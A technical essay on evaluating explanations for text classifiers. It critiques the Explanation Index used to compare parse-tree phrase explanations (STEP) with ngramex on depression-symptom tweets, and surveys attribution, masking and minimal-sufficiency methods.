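Ngramex seems to slide a three-word window along the text. The paper describes this as partitioning the tweet, which would normally mean that the pieces don't overlap, but its printed examples do. For the film sentence, this gives "The film is", "film is not", "is not very" and "not very interesting". The last is the phrase missing from the parse tree. The other three break off in awkward places. Ngramex also can't return "not" alone or the full four-word verb phrase, and it can't return the whole text unless the text has only three words.

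### The Explanation Index

Farruque and colleagues proposed a score for comparing explanations, the *Explanation Index* (EI). They wanted it to favor several phrases over one, and short phrases over long ones. For a list of *n* phrases, it is the average of three factors multiplied together:

```
EI = (1/n) × sum over phrases of
     LengthScore × RankScore × Relevance

LengthScore = 1 − (words in phrase / words in text)
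RankScore   = 1 − (rank of phrase / n)
Relevance   = 1 if the phrase has the text's label, otherwise 0
```

They don't specify whether the top phrase has rank 0 or rank 1. Counting from 1, the film sentence works out like this:

| Rank | Phrase | Probability (invented) | LengthScore | RankScore | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The film is not very interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 2 | is not very interesting | 0.93 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
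| 3 | not | 0.78 | 0.833 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the three products is 0.111 / 3, or about 0.037. Farruque gives the range of EI as 0 to 1, with higher being better. This score is low mostly because of the formula, rather than the quality of the explanation. Only the middle phrase adds to the total. The whole sentence has a LengthScore of 0 because it is as long as the text, and "not" has a RankScore of 0 because it is last. Any other phrase in last place would give the same total.

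When ranks start at 1, the last phrase in any list of *n* phrases has rank *n*, so its RankScore is 1 − *n*/*n* = 0. If the list has only one phrase, EI is therefore 0 no matter how good the phrase is. For example, a review that is neutral except for one use of "boring" could have a perfect one-word explanation that scores 0.

The highest possible score is also much less than 1. Suppose every phrase were so short compared with the text that its LengthScore was almost 1. EI would then be nearly the average of the RankScores:

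```
(1/n) × [(1 − 1/n) + (1 − 2/n) + ... + (1 − n/n)]
  = 1 − (n + 1)/(2n)
  = (n − 1)/(2n)
```

This maximum rises with *n* but never reaches 0.5. If the whole text is ranked first, as in the film sentence, it takes the largest RankScore but contributes nothing, so the maximum falls to (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/(2*n*²), which is only 0.111 for three phrases.

Counting from 0 fixes the problem with single phrases, but the ceiling becomes (*n* + 1)/(2*n*). This falls as phrases are added, which is the opposite of what Farruque and colleagues wanted.

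| Phrases in the list | Ceiling, ranks from 1 | Same, whole text ranked first | Ceiling, ranks from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The last column is for lists that don't include the whole text. STEP's lists always include it, so with ranks from 0, the ceiling stays between 0.5 and about 0.56 for any list of two or more phrases, and extra phrases hardly matter. Dividing the rank by *n* + 1 instead of *n*, with ranks from 1, would give every list without the whole text the same ceiling of 0.5, but it also wouldn't reward having several phrases.

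Relevance has no effect on EI because both methods have already removed the phrases with the wrong label, which leaves only phrases whose relevance is 1. The classifier's confidence therefore affects EI only through the order of the phrases. If "is not very interesting" scored 0.79 instead of 0.93, it would still be second and EI would still be 0.037.

For ngramex, even the order is irrelevant. All its pieces have three words, so they all have the same LengthScore. If the text has *L* words and *m* pieces keep the label, then with ranks from 1:

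```
EI for ngramex = (1 − 3/L) × (m − 1)/(2m)
```

The formula does not depend on which pieces ngramex found. If the three windows containing "not" keep the label in the film sentence, ngramex's score is 0.5 × 0.333 = 0.167. That is four and a half times STEP's score, though few readers would prefer "film is not" and "is not very" to the verb phrase.

A useless classifier that labels every input "negative" can score even higher. It keeps all ten candidates from the film sentence, and their order is arbitrary because their scores are tied. With ranks starting at 1, EI would be between 0.24 and 0.36, with an average of 0.30 over all possible orders. This explanation scores about eight times higher than the one above, even though the classifier ignores the words in the sentence. EI tends to be higher for classifiers that give many short fragments the same label as the text, whether those labels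 are well founded or the classifier can't distinguish between the fragments.

### STEP against ngramex

With those faults in mind, here are the average scores from the conference version:

| Classifier | Micro-F1 | EI with STEP | EI with ngramex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART (entailment) | 0.5205 | 0.1261 | 0.1398 |
| USE (sentence vectors) | 0.5142 | 0.2439 | 0.1978 |
| DSE (averaged word vectors) | 0.4557 | 0.1605 | 0.1769 |

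STEP did better with USE, and ngramex did slightly better with the other two. The standard deviations are large, from 0.097 to 0.128. According to the preprint, Farruque and colleagues averaged EI over the correctly labeled tweets in one test set of about 50. If the classifiers got roughly half of them right, as the Micro-F1 scores suggest, each average comes from about 25 tweets and has a standard error of 0.02 or a little more. The gap of 0.046 for USE, which Farruque and colleagues call significant, is about twice that, and the other two gaps are smaller than one standard error. They also compare the classifiers with one another, but those comparisons are harder to interpret because each classifier's EI is averaged over a different set of tweets.

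Farruque repeated the comparison for the thesis with 539 tweets, which four annotators, two of them clinical experts, had labeled. The classifiers were similar but used different sets of descriptions:

| Classifier and descriptions | EI with STEP | EI with ngramex |
|---|---|---|
| USE, lexicon of depressive phrases | 0.2325 | 0.1921 |
| USE, combined descriptions from rating scales | 0.1214 | 0.0981 |
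| BART, combined descriptions from rating scales | 0.1435 | 0.1580 |
| DSE, short headings from DSM-5 and a rating scale | 0.1307 | 0.1870 |

On the larger set, STEP was again ahead for USE, and ngramex was again ahead for BART and DSE. The tree's advantage on this measure therefore depends on the classifier. It also depends on the descriptions, since the two USE rows have the same encoder, but changing the descriptions cuts its EI almost in half.

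Farruque and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the 2021 results. BART was the most accurate and had the lowest EI, which they took as confirmation that entailment scores are worse than cosine similarity at finding the important phrases. But BART was only 0.006 more accurate than USE, and their conclusion doesn't follow because EI doesn't measure importance. BART may have kept fewer short phrases because it was more selective, or because it handles fragments badly. In the thesis, Farruque leans toward the second explanation, suggesting that STEP's phrases are sometimes too short for BART and DSE to represent properly. This is plausible for BART, because it's harder to say what a single word like "night" entails than to judge whether a sentence entails "Insomnia".

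The explanation for the difference between STEP and ngramex is less convincing. In the conference version, Farruque and colleagues suggest that STEP scored higher with USE because its phrases are more coherent than arbitrary three-word pieces. The thesis gives the same coherence as a possible reason why STEP scored lower than ngramex with BART and DSE. EI has no term for coherence, so EI scores can't support either explanation.

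### Two tweets

Farruque and colleagues print two tweets on which STEP and ngramex disagree. The classifier was USE with the lexicon, and the label for both tweets was "feeling worthless". Each entry shows the two phrases listed for that method.

| Tweet | STEP | EI | ngramex | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one understands me | "No one"; "No one understands me" | 0.15 | "No one understands"; "one understands me" | 0.1 |
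| I feel like utter shit | "feel like utter shit"; "shit" | 0.18 | "I feel like"; "feel like utter" | 0.21 |

The annotation guide in Farruque's thesis puts loneliness and the feeling that other people are unfriendly under worthlessness, so the label fits the first tweet.

STEP's phrases are easier to read than ngramex's. In the second tweet, they include the most important word, while both of ngramex's pieces stop just before it, yet ngramex gets the higher EI. Farruque and colleagues point this out and consider STEP's explanations better despite the score. In the first tweet, STEP gets the higher EI, but one of its two phrases is the whole tweet.

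In the ngramex column, the classifier still labels "one understands me" as feeling worthless, even though the phrase is missing the "No" that makes the sentence a complaint. It gives the same label to "I feel like", which has hardly any content. Neither phrase seems to express worthlessness. The classifier had to choose a symptom, and both phrases were probably a little closer to that one than to the others. STEP's phrases passed the same test, so although "No one" looks like a sensible explanation for a lonely tweet, keeping the label is no stronger evidence for it than for "one understands me".

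Recomputing the EI scores is tricky, because Farruque and colleagues paraphrased the tweets to protect the people who wrote them. The originals may have had a different number of words. For the first tweet, both printed scores come out exactly if ranks start at 1 and the text has five tokens, as it would if the program counted a final period:

```
STEP:     [(1 − 2/5) × (1 − 1/2) + 0] / 2 = 0.15
ngramex:  (1 − 3/5) × (2 − 1)/(2 × 2)     = 0.10
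```

ngramex would get 0.0625 with the four printed words. If ranks started at 0, it would get 0.19 with four words and 0.30 with five, so the example is fairly good evidence that the program counted from 1.

The 0.21 in the second row can't come from the five printed words. A five-word text has only three windows, and even if all of them kept the label, the score would be 0.4 × 0.333 = 0.133. If ranks started from 0, the lowest possible score would be 0.267. An original with seven words and four label-keeping windows would produce 0.214. Paraphrasing could easily explain the mismatch, so it doesn't show that the calculation was wrong, but nobody can check the score from the printed text.

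### What a better test would need

Farruque acknowledges that EI can reward short explanations that make no sense. The thesis lists the need for human judges as a limitation and leaves human evaluation for future work. The published comparison relies on EI and on Farruque and colleagues' reading of a few examples. It includes no ratings from clinicians or other readers and does not measure comprehensiveness.

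Measuring comprehensiveness would have taken only one extra classification per phrase. Checking only whether the label changes wouldn't be enough, because this kind of classifier assigns a symptom to whatever text is left. For example, removing "feel like utter shit" from the second tweet leaves "I", which also gets a symptom.

Human judgments were harder to find in 2021, but some datasets could now supply them. *ReDSM5* (2025) contains Reddit posts in which a licensed psychologist labeled every sentence for the nine DSM-5 symptoms and wrote a short reason for each label. Comparing STEP's phrases with these labels would show whether the phrases come from the right sentences, but not whether STEP chose the right part of a sentence.

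In *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (Bolegave and Bhattacharya, 2025), clinical psychologists and other mental health professionals highlighted phrases that showed evidence of depression in 1,017 social media posts averaging about 91 words. They were instructed to choose the shortest span that still expresses the symptom completely and makes sense by itself, which is close to what STEP is supposed to find. In one post, they highlighted "i hate myself so much", "i just feel so bitter", "they don't deserve me" and "i'm garbage". All four are complete clauses, so a correct parse tree would normally contain them.

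Bolegave and Bhattacharya used the highlights to evaluate explanations that language models wrote in 2025, by checking how many of the experts' spans appeared in each explanation. GPT-4.1 included 61.8% when it had no examples to follow, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet included 46.4%. They call this faithfulness, but agreement with experts is evidence of plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The measure also has the opposite bias to EI, because it doesn't penalize extra text. Copying out the entire post would get a perfect score. Bolegave and Bhattacharya suspect that length raised the scores, since the explanations written without examples were often longer and GPT-4.1's score fell to 57.8% when it was given examples.

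A fair test of STEP on these posts would count both the expert spans it misses and the unnecessary words it returns. It would also have to allow for very short texts. If a whole tweet is "i'm garbage", the experts' span is the whole text, so the right explanation has an EI of zero.

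## Measuring how much a phrase contributes to a prediction

STEP ranks phrases by the score each one gets as the classifier's only input. Other scoring methods can differ so much that the same phrase counts as evidence for the label under one method and against it under another.

### Alone, removed and on average

How much did "dull" contribute to the negative label for "The plot is dull and the acting is awful"? This could mean how negative the classifier finds "dull" by itself, how far the prediction falls without it, or how much "dull" adds on average over many contexts. Write *m* for the probability of the text's label, *p* for the phrase and *x* for the text:

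```
alone    =  m(p) − m(empty text)
removal  =  m(x) − m(x \ p)
average  =  mean over contexts c of [ m(c with p) − m(c without p) ]
```

The removal score is the same as comprehensiveness. The alone score is like sufficiency, except that it compares the phrase with an empty text instead of the full text.

Suppose the classifier gives the sentence a 0.97 probability of being negative with both adjectives, 0.95 with only one, and 0.50 with neither. For simplicity, assume the other words have no effect, so we only need to consider "dull" with and without "awful".

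| Measure | "dull" | "awful" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Removal | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.47 |

Together the adjectives raise the probability by 0.47. Scoring each adjective alone counts their shared evidence twice, while scoring each by removing it barely counts that evidence.

The average in the table is a *Shapley value*, which comes from a game theory formula for dividing a total among the players who jointly produced it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, notes that the alone and removal scores each use a single comparison, so they neglect complex interactions. Shapley values account for these interactions and always add up to the total, but computing them exactly requires running the classifier on every subset of the words.

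Using both the alone score and the removal score is a reasonable compromise, because they take little compute and fail in opposite situations. If a phrase has a high alone score and a low removal score, another part of the text probably provides similar evidence. The reverse pattern suggests that the phrase affects the prediction only in combination with other words, like "enough" in "I simply can't recommend it enough".

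Duplicate evidence is common in long documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, tested four models on questions whose answers appeared in more than one place in a document. When they masked only the place that the benchmark's annotators had marked, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they masked every copy they had found, only 20% to 53% did. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, but the gap was large for all four models. The paper distinguishes whether one region is necessary, whether the answer depends on the fact at all, and which copy the model read. Masking can settle the first two but not the third. Likewise, deleting words would not show whether the classifier used "dull" or "awful".

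Removing all the copies together is harder for sentiment than for facts, because a search for matching text would not detect that "dull" and "awful" both express a negative opinion.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, deliberately give redundant text a low score by crediting each part of a prompt only with information that the rest doesn't supply. For example, they say that if two people tell a walker to turn left, the explanation should mainly credit the first. But their formula gives exact duplicates zero each, so a repeated instruction would get no credit in either place, which is a clearer case of the removal score's problem.

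### Contextual decomposition

Another approach is to leave the text intact and track the phrase's influence through the network. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, did this for LSTMs with a method called *contextual decomposition*. It splits every hidden state *h* into two parts:

```
h = β + γ
```

Here β is what comes from the phrase alone, and γ is everything that involves other words, including their joint effects with the phrase. At the input, the vectors for words in the phrase go into β and the rest go into γ. Additions and matrix multiplications keep the parts separate. When the network multiplies two hidden quantities together, the product has four terms:

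```
(β₁ + γ₁)(β₂ + γ₂) = β₁β₂ + β₁γ₂ + γ₁β₂ + γ₁γ₂
```

The method assigns only β₁β₂ to the phrase. The full method also has rules for the network's constant terms. After the last word, it multiplies β by the output weights to get the phrase's score.

The difficult step is a curved function such as tanh, which squashes numbers into the range from −1 to 1. There is no unique way to divide tanh(β + γ) between its two inputs. Murdoch and colleagues average the effect of adding β first and the effect of adding it last:

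```
phrase's share = ½ [tanh(β) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)]
```

The main example for contextual decomposition is "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review. The phrase is negative, but "favorite" is a strongly positive word. The older methods tested, including removal, scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, which is how most people would describe the phrase. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contextual decomposition's word scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the weights of a simple linear classifier. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, reached 0.72, and the other methods reached at most 0.51.

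*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018) extended the method to other kinds of network and used its scores to build a hierarchy of phrases by clustering, without a parser. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) adapted the method to transformers for a different purpose. It measures how parts of a model contribute to other parts, to find the small subnetwork behind a particular behavior.

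### Should a phrase's score depend on its neighbors?

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei et al., 2019) argues that scores for the phrases in a tree need two properties. The first is *non-additivity*, which means that a phrase's score shouldn't have to equal the sum of its words' scores. If it did, the score for "not interesting" couldn't capture any effect that comes from combining the two words.

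The other is *context independence*, which requires a phrase to have the same score whatever surrounds it. The argument for this starts from what a tree of scores is supposed to show, namely what happens when phrases combine:

```
surplus = score(p₁ and p₂ together) − score(p₁) − score(p₂)
```

The surplus is only meaningful if the score for *p₁* doesn't already include the effect of having *p₂* next to it. Removal scores do include that effect. For example, "The film is not very interesting" has a 0.94 probability of being negative. Deleting "very interesting" leaves "The film is not", which might have a probability of 0.70. The removal score for "very interesting" is then +0.24, so a phrase of praise counts as evidence for a negative label because its score includes the effect of "not".

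Contextual decomposition also breaks the rule, despite its aim of isolating the phrase, because γ appears in the formula for the phrase's share. When β is 1, the share is 0.76 if the context contributes nothing (γ = 0) but 0.40 if γ is 2. The 2018 extension drops this average, but how it divides the constant terms still depends on γ.

Context independence is hard for a score to achieve, and readers don't always want it. In restaurant reviews, "cold" is good in "cold beer" and bad in "cold soup". A context-independent score for "cold" averages over such cases. That works in a tree, where the larger phrases have their own scores to capture the difference, but it could mislead someone who sees "cold" alone as the explanation for one review. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are partly *global*, meaning they describe the classifier's average behavior with the phrase as well as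 its behavior on the text at hand.

### Sampling and Occlusion

*Occlusion* is the removal score with padding in place of deletion. Padding tokens are the blanks that fill out short texts to a standard length. Jin and colleagues' *Sampling and Occlusion* (SOC) repeats the occlusion test in many different contexts:

1. Blank out the *N* words around the phrase.
2. Use a language model to fill the blanks, given the phrase and whatever is left of the text.
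3. Run the classifier on the new text.
4. Replace the phrase with padding, run the classifier again, and subtract.
5. Repeat with *K* different fillings and average the differences.

```
SOC score = (1/K) × sum over k of
            [ s(context k with the phrase) − s(context k with padding) ]
```

The *s* here is the classifier's raw score for the label, before softmax. The invented example below uses probabilities of "negative" because they are easier to read. The phrase is "very interesting", from the film sentence:

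| Sampled text | With the phrase | With padding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cast is always very interesting | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.35 |
| I found it all very interesting | 0.04 | 0.45 | −0.41 |
| The story is never very interesting | 0.90 | 0.65 | +0.25 |

The average is −0.17, so the phrase now correctly counts against the negative label. The longer phrase "is not very interesting" includes "not", which stays in every sample, so its score should favor the negative label. The sign changes at the node in the tree where "not" joins the phrase.

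Jin and colleagues tried the simpler method of getting contexts by looking up the phrase in the training data, but long phrases rarely occur twice. They therefore trained a language model on the same data, and used 20 samples and a context of 10 words. In their illustration, *N* = 1 means replacing one word on each side of the phrase. If *N* = 10 likewise means ten on each side, almost nothing of the original context remains in a treebank sentence of about 19 words. Results improved as *N* grew and then leveled off, which they take as a sign that words rarely interact at a distance. But the results would also level off if short sentences ran out of words to replace.

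In a long review, if "awful" is 50 words away from "dull", it stays in every sample and keeps hiding the effect of "dull". Jin and colleagues suggest using Shapley values instead of occlusion in such cases.

SOC also takes much more computation. Twenty samples need 40 classifier runs per phrase, so the 39 candidates from a 20-word sentence need 1,560 runs. At a hundredth of a second per run, this takes about 16 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for scoring every phrase alone.

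### Agreement with human phrase ratings

Jin and colleagues tested the methods on the treebank's parse trees. They trained classifiers on whole sentences only, scored every phrase, and correlated the scores with people's ratings of the phrases. BERT was about 92% accurate on sentences, and the LSTM about 82%.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and Occlusion | 0.6628 | 0.5649 |
| Sampling with contextual decomposition | 0.6015 | 0.5664 |
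| GradSHAP | 0.5991 | 0.5402 |
| Phrase alone | 0.4889 | 0.5588 |
| Occlusion | 0.4081 | 0.4899 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.3068 | 0.4727 |

The second row is another of their methods. It keeps contextual decomposition but averages the nonlinear functions over sampled contexts, which doubled the correlation on BERT.

Sampling helped a great deal on BERT but little on the LSTM, where scoring the phrase alone came within 0.01 of the best method with a fraction of the computation. The contrast was even greater for single words. Jin and colleagues compared word scores with the weights of a linear classifier, and scoring words alone gave a correlation of 0.68 on the LSTM but only 0.20 on BERT, where SOC reached 0.63.

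GradSHAP did surprisingly well. It computes word scores from gradients and belongs to the additive family, so it lacks the property that Jin and colleagues consider essential, but it beat scoring the phrase alone on BERT and nearly tied with their second method. Most phrases in the treebank probably don't involve a negation or a reversal, and a sum of word scores does well enough for phrases without one. A correlation over all phrases therefore isn't a sensitive test of whether a method captures how words combine.

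In a separate study, Jin and colleagues asked people to rank several visualizations of the same prediction by how much each made them want to trust the model. For BERT on the treebank, SOC ranked significantly higher than GradSHAP (*p* < 0.001) and the 2018 clustering method (*p* < 0.05). The study didn't include scoring the phrase alone on this task, but it did for an LSTM that identified relations between people and organizations, such as who is whose sibling. For the LSTM, sampling with contextual decomposition ranked highest, well ahead of both the original decomposition and scoring the phrase alone (*p* < 10⁻⁶).

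Both tests measure plausibility. A program that printed the treebank's ratings and never ran the classifier would get a perfect correlation of 1.0.

The correlation would be evidence of faithfulness if the classifier judged phrases as people do. An accurate classifier must agree with people about most sentences, but these classifiers weren't trained on phrases and could judge them strangely while still getting sentences right. The low correlation for scoring phrases alone on BERT could mean either that the method misrepresents BERT or that BERT reacts to fragments differently from people. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) avoids human labels because of this ambiguity. It masks the words that a method ranks highest and has a language model fill the gaps so that the classifier's label changes. A ranking is better if fewer words have to be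 masked.

### Fragments unlike the training data

In one experiment, Jin and colleagues gave an LSTM extra training on isolated words with the labels reversed, so that "interesting" alone became negative. The LSTM still classified sentences as accurately as before. But scores for words alone now had a correlation of −0.38 with the linear weights, and the correlation between scores for phrases alone and the human ratings fell to 0.09. With the two sampling methods, the correlations stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases.

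The alone scores correctly reflected how the classifier treated isolated words, but this had little to do with how it classified sentences. STEP would be vulnerable to the same trick. Nobody trains a real classifier this way, but a classifier trained only on full sentences has had no training on "interesting" alone either, so its output for that word may not be sensible.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme example. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token and comparing the two scores. The classifier never saw a lone mask in training, so the mask's score depends largely on factors such as the network's random initialization. The explanation therefore partly reflects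 chance, although people expect it to reflect what the classifier learned from data.

They then compared five ways of removing words, using BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each. They removed the same random words with each method and measured accuracy on the remaining text, so any difference came from the method of removal. Replacing the words with mask tokens and switching off the network's attention to them reduced accuracy the least. Compared with the best method, deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more, and replacing their vectors with zeros by up to 10.5 points more. Averaging over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it produces the most natural text. One likely reason is that a fluent replacement can add new evidence, as when filling the gap in "The plot is ___" with "gripping" changes the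 sentence's meaning.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found another problem with filling the gap. In "a good stepping stone", BERT predicts "stepping" with 98% probability, so the replacement is nearly always the original word, and "stepping" gets a score close to zero however much the classifier relies on it. The score stayed near zero even when they randomized the classifier's weights. Across several tests, they found no evidence that filling in a single missing word was better than deleting it.

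They also found that common tests favor whichever method removes words the same way the test does. On movie reviews, deletion scored best when the test deleted words, and BERT replacement scored best when the test replaced them with words BERT predicted. They warn that sufficiency and comprehensiveness also have this bias in principle.

SOC largely avoids the "stepping stone" problem because it samples only the words around the phrase. In one half of each comparison, the classifier therefore receives the phrase in a complete, more or less normal text. The other half still has padding in place of the phrase. This padding takes up little of the text when the phrase is a single word, but a long verb phrase can be most of the sentence. Jin and colleagues recognized this and tried sampling a replacement for the phrase as well, but it brought no improvement.

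Hase and colleagues' solution is to train the classifier on incomplete texts as well. They add a second copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of the words removed and the label unchanged. With BERT, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. It also made many explanations score worse. On one question-answering dataset, the comprehensiveness of the best explanations from a random search fell from 0.56 to 0.32. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are too easy to get with ordinary classifiers, because some odd subset of words will usually push the confidence close to 0 or 1. A parse-tree method could get a strong score in the same way, though a search limited to 39 grammatical phrases has fewer odd subsets to find.

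The problem persists in newer models. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that masking words systematically shifted Llama-3.1-8B's answers to medical questions toward some options. They correct for this by adjusting the model's output scores with a small linear function, without changing the model itself. The function is fitted so that predictions on masked texts match those on the originals, and for a two-label classifier it has only six fitted numbers. It often removed more of the bias than retraining did. Their evidence that it also improves explanations comes from brain scans, so we can only guess whether it would help rank phrases.

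Another option is to alter the text less, so that no word has to disappear completely. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes tests that randomly blank out parts of each word's vector, keeping more of the vector for words that an explanation ranks highly.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has the strictest definition of faithfulness, under which an explanation that relies on masked inputs can be faithful only if the model was trained on such inputs. This rules out phrase-alone scores, occlusion and the padded half of SOC for an ordinary classifier. A classifier trained by Hase and colleagues' procedure could meet the condition, but its explanations wouldn't necessarily apply to the classifier it replaced.

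## How short a phrase can be and still suffice

STEP returns phrases of every length that keep the label, from the whole text to single words. A reader who wants one explanation will usually want the shortest phrase that is good enough, and the choice depends heavily on what "good enough" means.

### Minimal sufficient constituents

A constituent *r* is sufficient if the probability of the label falls by no more than a chosen tolerance *t* when the classifier reads *r* instead of the full text *x*:

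```
m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ ≤ t
```

A *minimal sufficient constituent* meets this condition while no smaller constituent inside it does.

In the STEP example, "The film is not very interesting" had a 0.95 probability of being negative, "is not very interesting" had 0.93, "not" had 0.78, and every other phrase had less than 0.5. If a phrase only has to keep the label, the only minimal phrase is "not". If it has to reach 0.9, which is a tolerance of 0.05, the minimal phrase is "is not very interesting". Most readers would prefer the verb phrase, but the choice depends entirely on the threshold.

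*Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) makes a similar distinction for the reasoning that language models write before answering. Some subsets of the steps preserve only the answer, while others also keep the probabilities of all the answers within a tolerance.

A search for minimal sufficient constituents can start from the words and work up:

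```
find(node):
    results = []
    for each child of node:
        add find(child) to results
    if results is empty and node is sufficient:
        results = [node]
    return results
```

The search tests a phrase only if nothing inside it has passed. With the 0.9 threshold, it tests nine of the ten phrases in the film sentence and skips the root. A sentence of *n* words needs at most 2*n* − 1 tests.

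A text can have several minimal sufficient constituents. In "The plot is dull and the acting is awful", "dull" and "awful" each reach 0.9 alone, so the search returns both. The results never overlap, because two phrases in a tree are either nested or separate, and nested phrases can't both be minimal. Without a tree, minimal selections of words can overlap, and a 20-word sentence could have up to 184,756 of them, the number of ways to choose 10 words from 20.

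Finding the smallest selection is also hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, prove that it is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, even when a fixed filler such as a mask token replaces the missing words. No known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and getting close to the smallest size is hard too. Searching only the tree's constituents avoids this difficulty because there are so few of them, but the smallest sufficient constituent may be longer than the smallest sufficient selection. For example, the two words "not interesting" might get 0.92, but they can't form a constituent because they aren't next to each other in the sentence.

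Bassan and colleagues also describe stricter kinds of sufficiency. A test can sample many replacements for the missing words instead of using one fixed filler, or it can require that no replacement within a certain range changes the label. Sampling would probably show that "not" is a weak explanation, because a language model could easily build praise around it, such as "not a dull moment", and the classifier would then change its label.

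### Longer phrases that suffice less

It's natural to assume that adding words makes a phrase more sufficient, but the extra words can contain opposing evidence. Here are some invented probabilities of "negative" for "A film with a wonderful cast and a dull script bored me":

| Constituent | Probability |
|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0.97 |
| A film with a wonderful cast and a dull script | 0.40 |
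| a wonderful cast and a dull script | 0.42 |
| a dull script | 0.93 |
| dull | 0.88 |
| bored me | 0.94 |
| bored | 0.86 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the minimal sufficient constituents are "a dull script" and "bored me". A top-down search that looks inside a phrase only if the phrase passes would find "bored me" but miss "a dull script", because that phrase is three levels below the ten-word subject, which fails.

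The advantage of stopping early is that every phrase it returns stays sufficient as the search adds the surrounding text back, one node at a time. "A dull script" does not stay sufficient, because the praise for the cast cancels it out. An explanation could include the phrase but note that its effect depends on leaving out the text around it.

Real classifiers can also become more confident as a text becomes meaningless. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng, Wallace and colleagues gave a question-answering model a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model answered correctly with 0.78 confidence. When they cut the question to just "did", it gave the same answer with 0.91 confidence.

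### Choosing a length

The simplest rule is to limit the phrase to a fixed share of the text. This makes methods easy to compare, since none can improve its sufficiency by returning more words. But the rule suits parse trees poorly, because constituents come only in certain lengths. In the film sentence, they have one, two, four or six words. A limit of 20% allows only single words. Raising it to 40% adds "The film" and "very interesting", neither of which is negative. The limit must be about 67% to include the verb phrase.

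A threshold on the classifier's score lets the phrase length vary with the text, but a fixed threshold of 0.9 may rule out every phrase if the full text scores only 0.7. A tolerance, such as a fall of at most 0.05 from the full text's score, avoids this because the full text always passes. It can still be too lenient, because even an empty input may pass if the classifier favors one label by default.

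Carton and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the score. Leaving out their limits at 0 and 1, the result is the share of the probability gained between the empty input and the full text that the phrase recovers:

```
normalized sufficiency = [m(r)ⱼ − m(empty)ⱼ] / [m(x)ⱼ − m(empty)ⱼ]
```

Higher is better on this scale. In the film example, if an empty input gets 0.50, "is not very interesting" scores 0.43/0.45, or 0.96, and "not" scores 0.28/0.45, or 0.62. On real data, the correction showed that the human rationales for harmless Wikipedia comments were barely more informative than no text. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) uses the same measure for decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, with a fully masked text instead of an empty one.

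Another option is to choose the length separately for each text. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* ranks the words by importance, removes the top one, then the top two, and so on up to a limit. It keeps the length at which the removal changes the classifier's output most. The same procedure can also choose the ranking method and whether the words must be consecutive.

The experiments used BERT and two related models on four datasets. With a limit of 20% of the text, the average rationale shrank to 15% or 16%, and with a limit of 10% it shrank to 7%. The paper reports that the shorter rationales were more comprehensive in most cases, but this was true in only 25 of 48 comparisons with fixed-length rationales, and in none of the 12 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Sufficiency improved in only 2 of the 48 comparisons, and was otherwise between 0.7 and 1.0 times its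 value for the fixed-length rationales.

This is expected of a method that chooses phrases by removing them. In the film sentence, it would probably choose "not", since removing that word leaves "The film is very interesting". Removing the whole verb phrase leaves the neutral "The film", which changes the output less.

The method's paper also gives an example where a fixed length is too short. For "It's just incredibly dull", a rationale limited to 20% of the text was "incredibly", which could just as well appear in praise of a film. Raising the limit to 40% gave "incredibly dull", which a parser would probably treat as an adjective phrase.

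Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, use an optimizer to determine how much text to keep. Every word gets a mask value between 0 and 1, and the optimizer adjusts these values so that the kept text scores high for the label and the rest scores low. The optimization also favors keeping little text and giving neighboring words similar values. The method has no explicit length limit, but someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize extra words.

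They also argue that a rationale should include some context even when a shorter one would suffice. If the only highlighted word is "good", the reader can't tell whether "not" came before it. Showing the surrounding words confirms that it didn't. A parse tree makes this easy, because an explanation can show the minimal phrase within the next larger constituent.

### Rationales from the sentiment treebank

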